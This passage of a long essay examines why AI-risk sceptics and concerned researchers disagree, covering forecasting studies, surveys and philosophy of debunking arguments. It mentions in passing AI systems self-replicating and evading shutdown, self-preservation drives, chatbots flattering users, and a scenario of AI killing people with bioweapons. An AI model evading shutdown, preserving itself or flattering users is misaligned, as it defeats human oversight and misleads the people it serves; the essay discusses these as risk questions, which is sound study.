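| Influence | Ordinary | Rises towards the group's | Small, unless they join |
| Selection | Already high | Small | Small |
| Information | Ordinary | Rises with study | Large |

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tested the last column most thoroughly. In a tournament it ran in 2022, four months of discussion between specialists and generalists moved neither side much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and far more help. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) described the result in 2024 and was published in the journal *Risk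 Analysis* in December 2025.

The institute recruited eleven sceptics, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions. It also recruited eleven concerned participants, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. Most of these were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the field. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with an opponent in which both had to summarise the other's view.

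At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Eight weeks later, the median was 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of anything the sceptics had told them.

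It is fairly common for opponents to work together without changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried such a collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the study. Its staff recommended the first candidates for the concerned group and reading for the sceptics, including essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders. A funder that gives heavily to AI safety would presumably have liked the sceptics to become more concerned, but their views hardly changed, so the funding probably doesn't explain the main result. The recruitment is a bigger limitation. The concerned participants came largely through one network, so they can't be taken to represent everyone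 who worries about AI, such as the academics in the AI Impacts surveys.

### Four possible reasons for the gap

The institute examined four explanations of why the groups disagreed, starting with a lack of contact. Some readers of the 2022 results suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for doom. Others suspected that the specialists spent too much time with people who shared their worldview, which is a mild version of the influence explanation. If either group of readers was right, long and careful discussion should have brought the superforecasters' and specialists' views closer together.

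The institute checked whether sceptics and concerned participants understood each other by asking everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Sceptics could explain why many different goals might lead an AI to seek power, and concerned participants could explain why killing every human is hard. Some people still felt misunderstood, and listing an argument takes fairly little understanding of it. Rosenberg and colleagues call the result moderate evidence that the disagreement isn't due to a lack of contact or understanding.

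The result also counts against the simplest form of the information explanation, in which anyone who understands the case for doom comes to believe it. The typical sceptic spent two working weeks on the question, could restate the case, and still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The result is weaker evidence against influence, because thirty-one hours of work on the project is little compared with years among like-minded colleagues, and the concerned participants kept those colleagues throughout. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, listed the other side's social circle among the best arguments for a lower risk, writing that the concerned team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

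Perhaps the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. To find out, participants and staff came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might change someone's estimate. The institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

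The typical pair on this question was Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, the gap between them would grow from about 23 percentage points to about 30, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely would. If METR doesn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. Both thought METR probably wouldn't, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point. Some popular topics would do even less to reduce disagreement. The median member of each group wouldn't have changed their estimate at all on learning that the US economy had grown by 4% a year, that the government required testing of AI before release, or that AI had become a partisan issue.

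The groups' views were closer over the longer term. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median sceptic put the chance of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making people's lives miserable within the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, and the sceptics expected most of it later. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. "Sceptic" is therefore a poor label for some of them, including one who wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

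The last explanation was a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and the concerned group answered that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed in much the same way.

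People could pick up such an outlook from their friends or from their work. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that mostly resolve within a year or two, where predicting little change is often right. The study can't distinguish between these origins, because the institute chose people who already disagreed and had no record of how they came to disagree.

### Whose change of mind would count

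The institute scored each question by how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate, given the size of the possible change and how likely it was. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group's highest-scoring question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

For the sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, in 2030, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. If that happened, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. It would rise to the same figure if METR found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. The median sceptic would therefore be swayed about as much by other forecasters changing their minds as by direct evidence that AI is dangerous.

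The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their p(doom) had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%.

Neither group gave nearly as much weight to the other's authorities. The concerned participants would give some weight to superforecasters changing their minds. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their view at all. As a result, the answer to this question would widen the disagreement between the groups more than the answer to any other in the study. Both groups thought the researchers probably wouldn't become that much less worried. If they don't, the concerned group will worry slightly more, the sceptics will stay where they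 are, and the typical disagreement will grow by about 10% on the institute's measure.

This looks like evidence that people believe what their friends believe, and Rosenberg and colleagues point out two possible explanations. People may defer to their social or intellectual peers, or they may learn from them, reasoning that if people whose judgement they trust have changed their minds, some surprising new information must have come to light. The researchers think learning is more likely but leave separating the two to future work.

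Suppose a hiker sees three experienced companions turn back. She may follow because they have probably noticed bad weather, or because she doesn't want to walk on alone. To find out which, we could tell her that they only went back for a forgotten lunch. If she was learning from them, she will carry on. The institute could similarly have asked its participants how much they would change their minds if the five researchers had become less worried for a reason that later turned out to be wrong. One sceptic, called Gus in the report, came close to answering this when asked about the alignment researchers. Gus said it would "depend on why they are changing their mind", which is what someone who was learning from them would say.

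The effect is also small. The institute compared each question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. The question about their own peers was about 2.4% as informative as the perfect question for the median concerned participant, and 1.2% for the median sceptic. It was still the most informative question on the list for 2030, because none of the others told participants much either. Each group had only eleven people, so most of the rankings are shaky, though the institute found that the top few held up reasonably well when it allowed for chance.

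Even if everyone was learning rather than conforming, the company people keep would still affect what they believe. A safety researcher who trusts other safety researchers and a forecaster who trusts other forecasters could each respond sensibly to the news they hear and still disagree for decades.

### Experts who know the vocabulary

One survey seems to favour the information explanation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published conference papers, and got 111 responses. Their opinions formed two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable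 agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some AI safety terms. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

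Learning the arguments may lead some people to take AI risk more seriously, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

Knowing the terms is also a doubtful measure of knowing the arguments. About half the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence means, although most of them barely knew the term. Yudkowsky coined another term on Field's list, "coherent extrapolated volition", in 2004. Somebody who knows it well has probably spent time on the community's forums or with its members, so the question measures whom people associate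 with as well as what they know.

The sample makes this worse. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey and included Field. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so even a small number of them would strengthen the correlation. Leaving them out of the analysis would show whether the correlation holds among other researchers.

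Field ran a small experiment that could have separated cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. No passage changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If sceptics merely lacked information, Russell's summary of the alignment problem should have changed some of their minds. But the reading took under five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect. Field interprets the result as a sign of robust worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that sceptics mainly need to hear the arguments.

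### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines the arguments people give in public, using transcripts of Lex Fridman's podcast, an interview show whose guests have included many AI researchers. The latest version covers episodes from 2018 to March 2026. Language models split what each guest said about AI's risks into conclusions and premises, and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

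Koçak and colleagues then used the models to compare more than 9,000 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and find where the reasoning differed. The researchers counted root disagreements, meaning those that wouldn't disappear if the two speakers settled some other point. About 40% were over cause and effect, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

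This counts somewhat against the idea that the two sides are tribes with different values. The study can't show whether guests hold their views because of the arguments, and Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. A guest who picked up a belief from friends probably picked up their arguments too, and would repeat them on the show. Forecasts and causal claims about machines that nobody has built are also very hard to check, so people may rely heavily on those they trust. The study is therefore compatible with influence, selection and information.

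### An hour at Harvard

Selection is easiest to see in the survey that Kestin and Soares took at the Harvard event. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey, their median was 5%. The Harvard talk and discussion raised the audience's average by about six points. Who came to the event seems to have mattered far more than what they heard there. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

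Attendees who had already heard the most about AI risk arrived with about the same estimates as the rest. This is more puzzling, since both the influence and the information explanations imply that they should have been more worried. Selection could hide such a difference, because someone who knows little about AI but still goes to a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is probably alarmed already, while a specialist may just be curious.

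By the end, attendees who had known less beforehand tended to give higher estimates than those who had known more. Those who had heard only a little about the subject also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Confidence and estimates tended to rise together, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were really updating their beliefs. But someone swayed by a sympathetic crowd would also feel more confident.

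The event did change some minds in the short term, which selection alone can't explain. But we can't tell whether the arguments or the crowd changed them, because the audience was exposed to both at once. Answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but doesn't remove it. A better test would have been to send half the people who signed up a transcript to read alone. If their estimates rose as much as those of the people in the hall, the arguments would explain the change.

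### Following people from before they join

The EA Survey and the LessWrong census, which collect responses from members of the two communities, are the obvious sources of evidence on longer-term effects, but a single round of either could easily mislead. Suppose members who joined ten years ago were more worried about AI than newcomers. The community might have persuaded them, or the evidence they read over those years might have. Less worried people who joined with them might have left. Or the people who joined then might have been more worried from the start. Distinguishing between these explanations would require surveying the same people repeatedly, including those who leave.

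Training programmes could test this better, because they turn people away. MATS, for example, could ask all its applicants for their p(doom), ask again two years later, and compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Both groups wanted to join, so selection should affect them about equally. If the estimates rose more among those accepted, something about taking part had raised them. To find out whether it was the company they kept or the material they read, MATS could pay half of the narrowly rejected applicants to work through its reading list on their own.

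## When does the origin of a belief count against it?

Suppose MATS ran that comparison and found that the applicants it accepted became more worried than those it narrowly rejected, though both groups had read the same papers. This would show that the people someone spends time with can raise her estimate of how likely doom is. It wouldn't show that the higher estimate was wrong, because friends can talk a person into something true. Philosophers disagree about when a person should be less confident in a belief because her friends led her to it.

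### Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim purely because of where it came from. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, invented a character to mock a common form of it. As a boy, Ezekiel Bulver hears his father correctly maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of your argument" (quoted in John Locke Foundation, 2019), so he can assume his opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining the mistake. Lewis called this Bulverism and had the Freudians and Marxists of his day in mind.

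Lewis compared testing a belief for wishful thinking to checking a bank balance. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he is rich, and we suspect him of wishful thinking. We can't find out whether he has the money by studying his wishes. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis says we have to work through the sum ourselves, and look for psychological causes only if we find an error.

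People arguing about AI often criticize both the arguments for a belief and the group it comes from. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that discussions of AI as an existential threat share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and EA communities. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the remark and largely agrees. The habit is to start with a couple of assumptions and reason abstractly from them, adding one dubious assumption after another. That is a criticism of the arguments, and anyone can test it by looking for the dubious assumptions. The remark about membership adds nothing to it, because the strength of the reasoning doesn't depend on who belongs to these communities.

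Pinker and Scott Alexander kept closer to Lewis's order in their public argument in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) promised to answer Pinker's four arguments before attacking his honour. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that he only needs this trend to continue past the human level. Readers can judge that reply without considering whether Pinker behaved well.

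Pinker's response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with the most lurid passage of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In that passage, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker also notes that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The scenario is not impossible just because it sounds absurd.

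Lewis's rule works for the bank balance because anyone with the accounts can do the sum. If the accounts were lost and we had only the man's word, it would matter a great deal whether he tended to imagine himself rich.

### Kahane's debunking argument

The philosopher Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) sets out more exactly when origins matter. Its first example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, that wouldn't count against the views, because Marx gave reasons for them, and to reject them we have to find something wrong with those reasons. But if a woman decides what to believe by flipping a coin, she can't reasonably keep the belief once she realises how she came by it, because the coin has no connection with the facts.

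Kahane gives the general form of a debunking argument:

- **Causal premise:** a process X explains a person's belief that p.
- **Epistemic premise:** X does not track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the person's belief that p is unjustified.

He relies on an intuitive idea of tracking the truth, which he illustrates with the example of a doting mother. She would admire what her son does just as much if he did the opposite, so her admiration is not evidence about his conduct.

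A debunking argument shows only that a belief is unjustified, and the belief may still be true. A man who thinks his house has dry rot because a fortune-teller said so may be right. Someone who put doom at 90% purely because of a debunked process should return to the probability his other evidence supports, which may be far from zero. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking at once.

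Someone applying the argument to AI doom might argue that a researcher expects a catastrophe because she belongs to the rationalist community, that the community would have led her to expect one whether or not the danger was real, and that her expectation is therefore unjustified.

### Does the community explain the belief?

The causal premise requires much more than a social cause somewhere in a belief's history. As Kahane points out, if Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no objection to relativity. The process has to explain the belief without help from anything that does track the truth. It must also explain why the person still holds the belief, because someone may start believing something for a silly reason, then look for good reasons, find them, and believe it for those reasons from then on.

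Several popular explanations of belief in AI doom cite causes that arose after the belief did. The Substack writer daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, says that Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark mistook their growing fame for proof that they were right, and now depend on doom for their money and status. But Yudkowsky came to his view in the early 2000s, long before it made him famous, though fame might help explain why he has kept it. Ball's story of an industry imposing the idea on the public can explain at most why some of the public believes it, because the idea is older than the companies.

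The causal premise is more plausible for someone who moved to Berkeley with a 20% estimate of doom and rose to 60% over two years without learning anything new about AI. Even then, the community explains only the increase. Kahane writes about beliefs that a person either has or lacks, but most people in this dispute hold probabilities, so a debunking argument could remove the increase and leave the original 20%.

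### Would it believe the same if AI were safe?

The epistemic premise holds only if the community would produce the same fear in a world where AI was safe. If people gain standing by being more frightened than others, as Sempere suspects, they would gain it whether or not AI was safe. But the results of experiments on models depend on how the models behave. A group that both rewards fear and runs experiments will form beliefs that follow the facts to some extent, so it is too crude to call the whole community a process that doesn't track the truth.

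One sign that a belief tracks the truth is that new information can change it. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned participants did lower their estimates because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the opposite charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded an AI company and write that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book isn't filled with the evidence its title leads readers to expect. If no possible observation counted against a story of doom, people could go on believing it even if AI were safe, which is what the epistemic premise requires.

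A prediction can be untestable until the event and still depend on the facts. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse under its first heavy lorry can't show it in advance, but her calculation would have come out differently if the beams had been thicker. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the question is whether different facts about AI would have led them to a different conclusion. Yudkowsky's early change of mind about building superintelligence suggests he was once open to persuasion, but it is less clear what would persuade him now.

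Kahane thinks a belief's origins matter most when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition, because an intuition has nothing else to support it. In the dispute over AI, people seem to rely on intuition when they decide how far to trust an argument with many steps, or how quickly the world can change. The institute's sceptics and concerned participants differed on both, and people in either group could have picked up their habits of judgment from colleagues. A good debunking explanation would weaken either group's position most on these two questions.

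Kahane is pessimistic about such arguments in ethics. A philosopher who dismisses her opponents' moral intuitions as products of evolution has to admit that evolution shaped hers too. Critics who say that doomers only believe what their friends believe have a similar problem, because the critics' own friends may have shaped their views.

### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what the words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he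 might do so because he had gone to Oxford, which was no reason to think the distinction sound.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses his case to examine when such a discovery should change what we believe. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Such influences are so common that they can't all count against our beliefs, or hardly anyone could reasonably believe anything.

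The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people could ignore the origins of their beliefs. If your reasons are good, he suggested, you can count it as luck that your upbringing inclined you towards them. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis is a fact about her and not about Maine.

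Roger White doubted that origins add any worry of their own. He thought Cohen's trouble came from intelligent people disagreeing with him. White also considered a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any students it had would reject the distinction. Cohen should still worry, but White argued that the plausible explanations of why all involve disagreement. White was also suspicious of any rule requiring independent evidence of our reliability before we trust our own reasoning. We could never supply that evidence for everything we believe, so the rule would lead to general scepticism.

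Vavova agrees that we should avoid such a rule, but she treats disagreement and bad influences as two different signs of error. If a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but anyone who learned of the brainwashing would have reason to doubt that opinion.

She illustrates her own answer with a volunteer who watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and leaves convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then tell the volunteer that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way. The volunteer now has a 50% chance of having misjudged the data. She can't reply, "Pet therapy does work, so I must have been in the half that wasn't primed," because that relies on the same judgement. The experimenters could have been primed too, but they have no evidence of it and needn't worry.

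From this, Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle. If you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must adjust your confidence to match, as far as you can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't a good reason, and you don't first have to prove that you are reliable.

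By this principle, Cohen probably should worry. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, and they couldn't both be right about the distinction, so the error could easily be his. He would have had somewhat less reason to worry if Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction had been a captivating teacher and Oxford's leading defender a dull one, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher for bad reasons.

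### "You would think differently if you had moved to Boston"

A critic might tell a safety researcher in Berkeley that she wouldn't believe in AI doom if she had lived in Boston. On its own, this is a weak objection. A doctor wouldn't hold most of her beliefs about the liver if she hadn't gone to medical school, but that is no reason to doubt them, because medical school is a good place to learn about livers. Similarly, the safety researcher may have found better evidence in Berkeley than she would have in Boston.

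The remark may not be true. Cohen chose Oxford on a whim, but many people move to Berkeley because they already worry about AI, and they would probably have kept worrying in Boston. The remark also applies equally to a sceptic in Boston who might have become a doomer in Berkeley, so it gives us no reason to trust one over the other.

The remark becomes a serious objection when there is also reason to think, as Cohen did, that people in the other place know the same arguments and judge them equally well. That is doubtful for many machine-learning researchers, since most of Field's respondents barely knew what instrumental convergence was. It is less doubtful for the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, who had studied the case for doom and could restate it. A concerned participant who considers the sceptics equally good judges has a reason to be less confident, and so does a sceptic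 who thinks the same of the concerned participants.

A person's own record can also be an independent reason to doubt their belief. Sempere's acquaintance, who put the probability of doom at 96%, did poorly on a test that had nothing to do with AI, and that is a reason for them to be less sure. Alexander similarly accuses Pinker of repeatedly underestimating the next generation of models since 2019.

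Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the view that more than one response to the same evidence can be rational. If she is right, someone in Cohen's position, who learns that another community would have led them to a different but equally rational view, needn't conclude that they have been irrational. Perhaps the sceptics and the concerned participants are both weighing theory against history in reasonable ways. Vavova replies that a person can still fail by their own standards, and Schoenfield suspects that Cohen may have done so. Permissivism is also little help to a minister who has to decide how much to spend on the problem and hears that 0.1% and 25% are both reasonable estimates.

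*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the discovery can still be a reason to investigate further. A researcher who notices that all her friends share her estimate of the risk doesn't have to change it immediately, but she could spend a week reading the best sceptics.

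### Laudan and Bloor

Sociologists and philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about how to explain what scientists believe. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed that sociologists should explain a belief only when its rational merits don't. If an astronomer accepted a theory because it best fit the evidence of the time, that explains the belief, and a sociologist has nothing to add. This holds even if the theory later turned out to be false, because people can have good reasons for a false belief.

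David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, had argued for the opposite approach a year earlier in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. His symmetry principle says that the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. On this view, a historian shouldn't use evidence to explain what the winners of a scientific dispute believed and politics to explain what the losers believed. Bloor accepted that beliefs also have causes that aren't social, and he wanted sociologists to explain sociology itself in the same way.

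The two approaches differ in how they explain why the researcher's estimate rose from 20% to 60% in Berkeley. Following Laudan, we would first ask what her evidence supported. If it supported 60%, we would need no further explanation. If it supported only 30%, friendship or status might explain the rest. Following Bloor, we would look at everything that influenced her, including the papers she read and the people she ate with. We would then do the same for a former classmate who joined a sceptical university department and stayed at 5%.

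Laudan's approach is hard to use here because the two sides disagree about what the evidence supports. Yudkowsky would say that the evidence explains the researcher's 60% and that the classmate's 5% needs a social explanation. Pinker would probably say the reverse. So each side could follow Laudan's rule and give social explanations only for its opponents' beliefs. Bloor's approach avoids this, but it can make evidence seem less important than it is. AI researchers in very different circles came to agree that larger models generally do better on tests, and the test results explain this agreement much better than the researchers' friendships do.

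Neither approach lets a critic use a social explanation to show that a belief is irrational. Bloor holds that rational beliefs have social causes too. Laudan requires the critic to show that the reasons for a belief are inadequate before offering a social explanation, which is much the same order Lewis recommended.

Kahane's epistemic premise adds a test that both approaches lack, which is whether the process that produced a belief tracks the truth. Social processes can do this well or badly. Forecasting tournaments are social, and they give people status for being right. Rewarding the most alarming or the calmest answer is also a social process, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

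### "Argument Screens Off Authority"

Yudkowsky discussed a closely related problem in "Argument Screens Off Authority", a LessWrong essay from December 2007. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it makes sense to trust the geologist much more. But once the listener has heard the full argument for a claim and can judge it, the speaker's credentials add much less.

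He borrowed the idea of screening off from the study of cause and effect. In an ideal case, the truth of a claim affects which good arguments exist for it, and those arguments affect what experts believe. If experts' opinions depend on the truth only through the arguments, then for a reader who knows the arguments:

P(claim | argument, expert's opinion) = P(claim | argument)

Similarly, if a friend tells you a thermometer reads 30 degrees, that is useful, but once you have read the thermometer yourself, your friend's report adds nothing.

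The same reasoning applies to facts that discredit a speaker. A reader who could fully assess the case for doom would not need to consider Hinton's Turing Award or the history of Leverage Research. Yudkowsky's principle therefore rules out both attacking his arguments through his community and defending them with famous names.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. A good expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and readers won't find that evidence in an argument whose writer didn't know of it. Judging whether one step follows from another can also take intuition that comes only with years of experience. The formula holds only roughly when the argument is incomplete or the reader is inexperienced. Readers can also misjudge their own ability, because a skilled writer can make a bad argument feel convincing.

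The principle applies more to some steps in the case for doom than to others. Most readers can follow the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a system some reason to avoid being switched off, so they don't need to know who thought of it. They will find it much harder to judge whether good behaviour in training will last once a system is more capable than its makers, so they may reasonably give some weight to what specialists think. Other steps are testimony, such as Coxon's report about what executives say in private, so his honesty matters.

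Duncan has a stronger argument when he says that the rationalists' history matters because the community's alumni are now "asking for public trust on AI". Trust does depend on who is asking for it, but only some of that history is relevant. The complaint that CFAR staff hid their aims from participants, if true, bears on whether those staff are candid about AI. Duncan also accuses the community of incubating "race science" and a liking for autocracy. Such views may be a good reason to keep its members out of government, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those members report safety test results accurately.

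### Is the case for doom a worldview?

Sigal Samuel's Vox essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book is titled *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. The title sounds like Bulverism, because it dismisses their reasoning and hints at a salesman's motives. The essay itself is fairer, calling many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling" and spending several paragraphs on them. Samuel explains, for example, that companies grow AI models from huge amounts of text instead of assembling them from parts they understand, and that chatbots have kept flattering users in dangerous ways even after their makers tried to stop it.

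Samuel also read the opposing case, that AI is a normal technology that society can adapt to, and found it compelling too. She compares the experience to the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. She trained in philosophy and usually compares arguments easily, but she struggled to keep both of these in mind at once. She took this as a clue that she was dealing with two worldviews, each made up of assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction and values.

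The difficulty is weak evidence for that conclusion. A student can find two proofs with opposite conclusions convincing and later discover that one of them divides by zero. What Samuel noticed may be due to the difficulty of the subject or to good writing on both sides.

There is better evidence that Samuel is right about the worldviews. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups understood each other's arguments and still disagreed, apparently because their broader outlooks differed. But this is no reason to discount only the pessimists. Samuel describes both camps as having a worldview, though her title doesn't mention this.

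Calling something a worldview also doesn't make it immune to argument. Samuel says a faulty assumption or a smuggled value can hide inside a whole story, and that to know whether to believe it "you have to pick the story apart". That is good advice, and following it means assessing the arguments.

The values are easier to separate from the prediction than she suggests. Yudkowsky told her that superintelligence is our species' only hope of colonising the galaxies. Someone who doesn't care about that might give up on superintelligence more readily than he would, or object to building even a safe one. But whether an unsafe one would kill everybody doesn't depend on how much anyone values colonising galaxies.

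Other reviewers of the book took more extreme positions. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the truth of the book's central claim as the only thing that matters. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* finds the book's content less interesting than what it leaves out, which the review calls a "deeply anti-human worldview". According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares don't care whether our species goes extinct and aren't opposed to building superintelligence. If that is true, people who want humanity to survive should be careful about joining their campaign, but they would still need to find out whether the machine that OpenAI or Anthropic is trying to build would kill them.

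## How much is agreement inside a close-knit group worth?

Few readers can check every step of the case for doom, so most have to rely partly on other people's opinions. Many of the people who say that AI could kill everyone know one another, have read the same books and work for the same few organisations. Their agreement is some evidence, but usually much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently. Probability theory offers a way to estimate how much weaker.

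### When someone's word is evidence

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are worn. If he says this to 90% of customers whose brakes are worn and to 30% of those whose brakes are fine, she is three times as likely to hear it if her brakes are worn as if they aren't. That number, three, is the likelihood ratio. She can use it to update her odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

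If she had thought there was a 10% chance that the brakes were worn, her odds were 1 to 9. They are now 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Another mechanic tells every customer that their brakes are worn. His likelihood ratio is 1, so hearing him instead would leave her estimate at 10%, even if he believes what he says.

When critics attribute a person's warning about AI to her friends or her past, they are making a claim about the warning's likelihood ratio, which is how probable the warning would be if the danger were real, divided by how probable it would be if the danger were not. If she would have warned of doom either way, the ratio is 1 and her warning is not evidence about the danger.

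### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published it in 1785. Suppose the members of a jury vote on a yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance of being right, which is above 50% and doesn't depend on whether the others are right. As the jury grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

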